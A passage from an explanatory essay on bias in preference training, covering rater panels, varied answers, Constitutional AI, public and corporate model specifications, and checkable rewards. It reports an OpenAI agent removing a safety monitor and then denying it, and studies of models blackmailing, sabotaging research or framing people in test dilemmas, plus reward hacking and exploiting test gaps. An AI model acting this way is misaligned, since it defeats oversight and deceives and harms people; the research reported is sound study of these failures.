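- A policy is robust if its average value to people stays above some minimum in all but a fraction δ of possible disturbances, such as hostile inputs or corrupted data.

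The definition of representation measures how accurately the reward model estimates a policy's average value, not diversity. Suppose a policy gives 60% of people a benefit of 1 and the other 40% nothing, so its average value is 0.6. If the reward model also estimates 0.6, the policy counts as perfectly representative. A policy that benefits nobody would count as equally representative if the reward model correctly estimated its value as zero.

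An average is also cheap to estimate. If people's benefits lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of randomly chosen people a developer would have to ask about one fixed policy:

n = ln(2/η) / (2ε²)

Here η is the accepted chance of missing the target. For ε = 0.01 and η = 5%, n is about 18,400. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so the same sample size would work for a city or the whole world. Choosing between policies takes a larger sample, but not drastically larger. To estimate the values of a million policies this accurately, a developer would need to fix the policies in advance and have about 87,500 people rate every one, or predict those people's ratings.

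This calculation is optimistic in other ways. It requires a truly random sample, and people must report how much they benefit, which a comparison doesn't reveal. Training also searches for policies with high estimated value, so it will tend to find ones whose value is overestimated. These problems are serious, but the number of people in the world doesn't cause them.

The treatment of robustness is inconsistent. The definition allows failure in a small share of disturbances, but the argument that combining representation with robustness is intractable requires good behaviour under the worst possible disturbance, which is much harder to achieve. The definition also sets no lower limit on the minimum acceptable value. If that minimum is low enough, an assistant that declines every request could easily satisfy all three definitions.

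Although the abstract of *Position* announces a proof, the paper states the trilemma only informally and gives no proof of it. Its main formula for the number of operations is

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. The paper uses n elsewhere for the size of the population. If it means the same here, the required work would fall as the population grew, which contradicts the claim that larger populations are harder to represent.

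The figures for current practice are no better supported. Sahoo and colleagues put ε above 0.3 to 0.5 across cultures and δ at about 0.1 to 0.2, but give no source or calculation. They cite three papers for the claim that frontier models learn from about 1,000 annotators. Those papers are about training methods, and one is the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, so they can't show how many people train a modern assistant. Sahoo and colleagues also say current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but Stiennon and colleagues used nearly 65,000 for summaries alone, and Anthropic's public dataset has about 160,000.

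Sahoo and colleagues concede that they offer no empirical test, that worst-case reasoning may overstate the costs, and that today's systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits". So even by their account, when a developer says that better representation is impossible, the limit is usually the developer's budget.

Some of the pressures they describe are real. Choosing annotators who agree with one another makes labels more consistent but can leave out minority views. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward fits small, distinctive groups less well. But a definition suited to that problem would limit the error for each group separately, and the number of answers needed would then depend on the number of groups. Estimating a policy's value in each of 200 countries, with the same accuracy as before, would take about 3.7 million answers. That is 200 times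 as many as for one average, which is expensive but feasible.

The amount of preference data needed grows exponentially only if a developer treats every combination of characteristics as a separate group with unrelated preferences. Fifty yes-or-no characteristics would define about 10^15 groups, more than 100,000 for every person alive. Almost all of those groups would be empty, and people in the rest would share many preferences with people in similar groups, so a developer could learn about several groups from the same answers.

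## Whether other raters or written principles remove the bias

A developer who thinks raters have biased a model can recruit different raters, use an AI judge that follows written principles, or reward only what a program can check. Each option addresses only some sources of bias. New raters, for instance, do little about the bias a reward model inherits from pretraining.

### Broader panels

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a sliding scale. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so instructions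 can't explain any bias in the scores.

Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was judging. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this could reflect different topics of conversation, but people also disagreed about answers to nearly identical prompts. In one group of such prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

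Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 people drawn from a representative sample tended to choose better models than panels of 10, and panels drawn from a single group tended to serve everyone else worse. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models with higher average ratings across the US population than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white Americans were worse off.

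No panel of raters could have satisfied everyone, since people chose even the US sample's most popular model only 45% of the time when it was one of up to four on offer. A broader panel can reveal such disagreement, but a developer still needs a rule for settling it, such as MaxMin-RLHF or Nash learning.

Broader panels also preserve any preference that most of their members share. PRISM's participants gave higher scores to longer answers and numbered lists, and lower scores to refusals, although such features explained only about 6% of the variation. People may also want things that are bad for them or others. Kirk and colleagues cite participants who want models to seem human, despite evidence that this can cause harm.

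PRISM's panel was broad for the field, but everyone spoke English and worked through the same online platform, and the sample still overrepresented white, Western and educated people. PRISM also trained no models, so it shows that the choice of raters matters but not how much a better choice would improve a finished assistant.

### Answers that nobody gets to choose

Even a perfectly representative panel can only choose among the answers it sees. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a language model writes four secular replies, raters who wanted a religious one can't show that preference by comparing them.

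Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers had picked some of the answers to express opposing values, such as traditional versus secular values, or self-expression versus survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

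People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models in the study varied much less, and their English answers almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average.

More random answers would be a slow fix. If each answer independently has the same chance p of expressing traditional values, the chance that at least one of four does is

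1 − (1 − p)^4

This equals 15% when p is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by asking one model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely.

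They then tested whether models could learn a given value from the more varied answers. They took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick the answer that better expressed a chosen value, and fine-tuned two Llama models on its choices. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, the tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. With varied answers, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the final comparison, so the experiment shows that varied answers make its preferences easier to learn, but not that people would be happier with the resulting models.

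The researchers used the same sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a much larger set of human comparisons. It compares with PRISM and with Anthropic's public dataset, counting that dataset's test portion, as follows:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Not in English | Prompts with at least 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | None |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | None |
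| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | 2,582 |

The last column matters because one judgement per prompt can't show whether people disagree. In Community Alignment, annotators also explained 44% of their choices, which could help researchers tell mistakes from differences in taste.

Zhang and colleagues' annotators preferred agreeable answers less strongly than Anthropic's did, but the broader panel may not be the reason. The researchers did not train a model on the new human comparisons.

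Varied answers carry a risk of their own, because what counts as varied depends on the language model that writes them. The reassuring theorem from Oko and colleagues also does not apply to them, because they are not drawn independently.

### AI judges that follow written principles

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some human comparisons with an AI system's judgements, in a method called Constitutional AI. The "constitution" was a short list of written principles. The training went like this:

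1. A model that had learned only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The developers trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers.
3. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt. An AI judge read a randomly chosen principle and estimated which answer fitted it better.
4. The developers trained a reward model on these judgements, together with human comparisons about helpfulness, and then used reinforcement learning as usual.

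The last two steps are still preference training.

The AI judge supplied all 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. At one minute each, people would have needed about 3,000 hours to make them, costing roughly $85,000 to $274,000 at the rates Community Alignment paid. But people still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, so their tastes affected that part of the reward.

An AI judge doesn't get tired or distressed, and anyone can read the principles it follows. But it has its own biases. Chat models trained on GPT-4's judgements moved towards American opinion much as Llama 2 Chat did, and AI judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them. A vague principle such as "choose the more harmless answer" lets these biases affect the choice, because the judge has to decide what counts as harm.

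Someone also has to write the principles and decide how much each one counts. When the judge draws a principle at random, adding similar principles gives them more combined weight. In the case of the landlord who wants a letter that will persuade a tenant to leave, a principle against deception might make the judge choose an honest draft 95% of the time, while three principles about serving the user each make it choose that draft 40% of the time. The honest draft then wins 54% of comparisons. If the developer adds two more such principles about serving the user, perhaps only to clarify what good service means, the honest draft's share falls to 49% and the false letter gets the higher reward.

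Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution itself combines people's preferences about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. Borrowing principles from a respected source does not avoid this. Anthropic drew some of its early principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Caputo uses this example to compare alignment with law, and cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that rules for the future are hard to write because their authors can't foresee all the facts and haven't fully settled their aims.

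### Principles written by the public

If the objection is that a company writes the principles, the public could write them instead. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.

Anthropic then combined similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for an AI judge. It estimated that about half of the ideas and values in the public's constitution overlapped with those in its own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

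Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, but the two models had similar political leanings.

This comparison is more informative than most because the models differed mainly in their constitutions. It suggests that public input can reduce stereotyping without making a model less useful. It is less clear why the political leaning did not change. The public may not have asked for a different one, or the leaning may have come from parts of the training that both models shared.

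The public's constitution left out statements without enough support across different groups of voters, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The model still has to respond when a user asks about such a conflict, and the constitution gives it little help. Anthropic's staff also decided which statements to merge and how to word the results, so the public didn't have complete control.

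### Principles in current models

Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe Anthropic's current constitution for Claude as a 20,000-word document that the company uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution.

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that a written specification of good behaviour can greatly affect the values a model learns from examples. After pretraining, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification, and only then taught them by example. Two models that learned from identical examples could adopt different values if their specifications differed. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma had also ended up with different values after training on the same comparisons, but that difference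 was accidental. A written specification lets developers choose the starting point deliberately, which could correct a bias from pretraining or replace it with the developers' own.

OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, as it explains in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*:

- faithfulness to human intent
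- harm minimisation
- honesty and transparency
- human agency
- care

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the gap between what people approve of and what they would want on reflection. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in cases they didn't anticipate. Under the spec, the model should consider how a user might respond with relevant information or more time to think. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs.

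Under the Spec, the model also should not adopt a point of view just because the user seems to want to hear it. But OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could let a model write briefly for one user and at length for another, but it does not remove the influence of tastes that most users share.

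The five values also conflict. Faithfulness to the landlord's intent favours a persuasive letter, while honesty and care for those affected rule out inventing a law. That case is fairly easy, and Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which teach little about difficult cases.

OpenAI decides what the Spec contains, although it has asked the public where they disagree with the balance the Spec strikes. It also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI is still exploring how to train models on the five values and has not published results, so there is no evidence that the new Spec reduces bias.

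### When training carries over to new situations

A written principle is only useful if the model follows it in situations its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

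They first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. It helped much more when the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning. The most efficient method used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
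| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The model trained to give advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the audit results, so it risks hiding a problem without fixing it.

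In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked into what caused the original misbehaviour and concluded that human feedback had probably not rewarded it. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, and the model had learned too little about how to behave when it could use tools and act on its own. If that was the cause, more representative raters judging the same chats would not have fixed the misbehaviour.

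The researchers don't fully understand why the methods work, and they don't claim that the methods would prevent reward hacking if the training tasks encouraged it. Claude itself wrote and revised the advice. Misbehaviour was about 1% with the final revision, in which Claude compared each answer with the constitution, and 19% without it, so the method depends on Claude's reading of a document that Anthropic wrote.

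Lindsey (2026), who leads Anthropic's research on the internal workings of its models, is less optimistic. He wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are consistent. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem when they trained on dilemmas that resembled the test, and they tried many datasets before finding ones that worked well. Their successes show that training can carry over, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. Kutasov and colleagues also ran their main experiments on older and smaller models than Anthropic's best current ones. Checking whether newer models have absorbed a principle may be harder, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving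 problems without writing out its reasoning.

Alignment failures are easier to fix when researchers can measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems that have public tests, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents needed a test to improve against, and there is no agreed test for the right answer to a moral dispute.

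### Rewards that a program can check

When a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a confident tone or a neat list doesn't raise the score, because there are no annotators to persuade and no reward model that could have learned their biases. Such checks can also help with sycophancy, because penalizing a model for agreeing with false beliefs requires a way to tell which beliefs are false.

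A reward based on tests is only as reliable as the tests. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, two simple tests were too few. If a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently, it passes two tests 25% of the time and ten tests about 0.1% of the time. More tests help a lot, but training steers the model toward mistakes the tests miss, so the actual rate at which wrong programs pass can be much higher.

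Training on checkable rewards isn't always faster either. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of a reward of 0 or 1 is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when the model is right half the time, but only about 0.001 when it is right once in a thousand attempts. Under the limit that Razin and colleagues proved, that drop in variance raises the minimum training time about sixfold. A strict check also gives a near miss the same zero as a nonsensical answer, whereas human comparisons can reward partial progress, as they did in the racing game Enduro.

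The larger limitation is that many questions have no answer a program can test. A program could check a summary of the abortion debate for accurate quotations and equal word counts for each side, but it could not determine whether equal space is fair or which arguments matter most. A developer could write a rule for this and have a program enforce it, but the program would then consistently apply the developer's view of fairness.

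A model trained mainly on checkable tasks also keeps the leanings it had on other tasks. Developers can check facts and code with programs and use people or written principles to judge the rest, but they still have to decide which questions belong in which group.

### The alternatives compared

| Alternative | Bias removed | Bias left | Bias added | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader panels | Views peculiar to a narrow workforce | Widely shared tastes, approval of convincing mistakes, inherited bias | Leanings of the people a recruitment platform can reach | Good that the choice of raters matters, weak on the effect in trained models |
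| More varied answers to compare | Missing options that some people would choose | Biases in how people choose | The writing model's idea of variety | Moderate, with an AI judge standing in for people |
| AI judge with written principles | Annotators' lapses and personal views on the questions the judge decides | Tastes in any remaining human comparisons, inherited bias | The judge's leanings and the authors' values | Good that it saves labels, weak that it reduces bias overall |
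| Principles written by the public | Some of the developer's influence over the principles | The judge's leanings, disputes without a consensus | Choices made by those who edit the principles | Moderate, from one comparison of two models |
| Training on reasons and a constitution | Some harmful behaviour that earlier training failed to correct | Reward hacking, failures that the tests miss | Values of the constitution's authors, leanings of the model that writes the examples | Fairly good for older Claude models in the situations tested |
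| Rewards a program can check | Raters' tastes and mistakes on testable questions | Existing leanings on everything else, disputes about values | Gaps in the checks that a model can exploit | Strong when the checks are thorough, none for disputed values |
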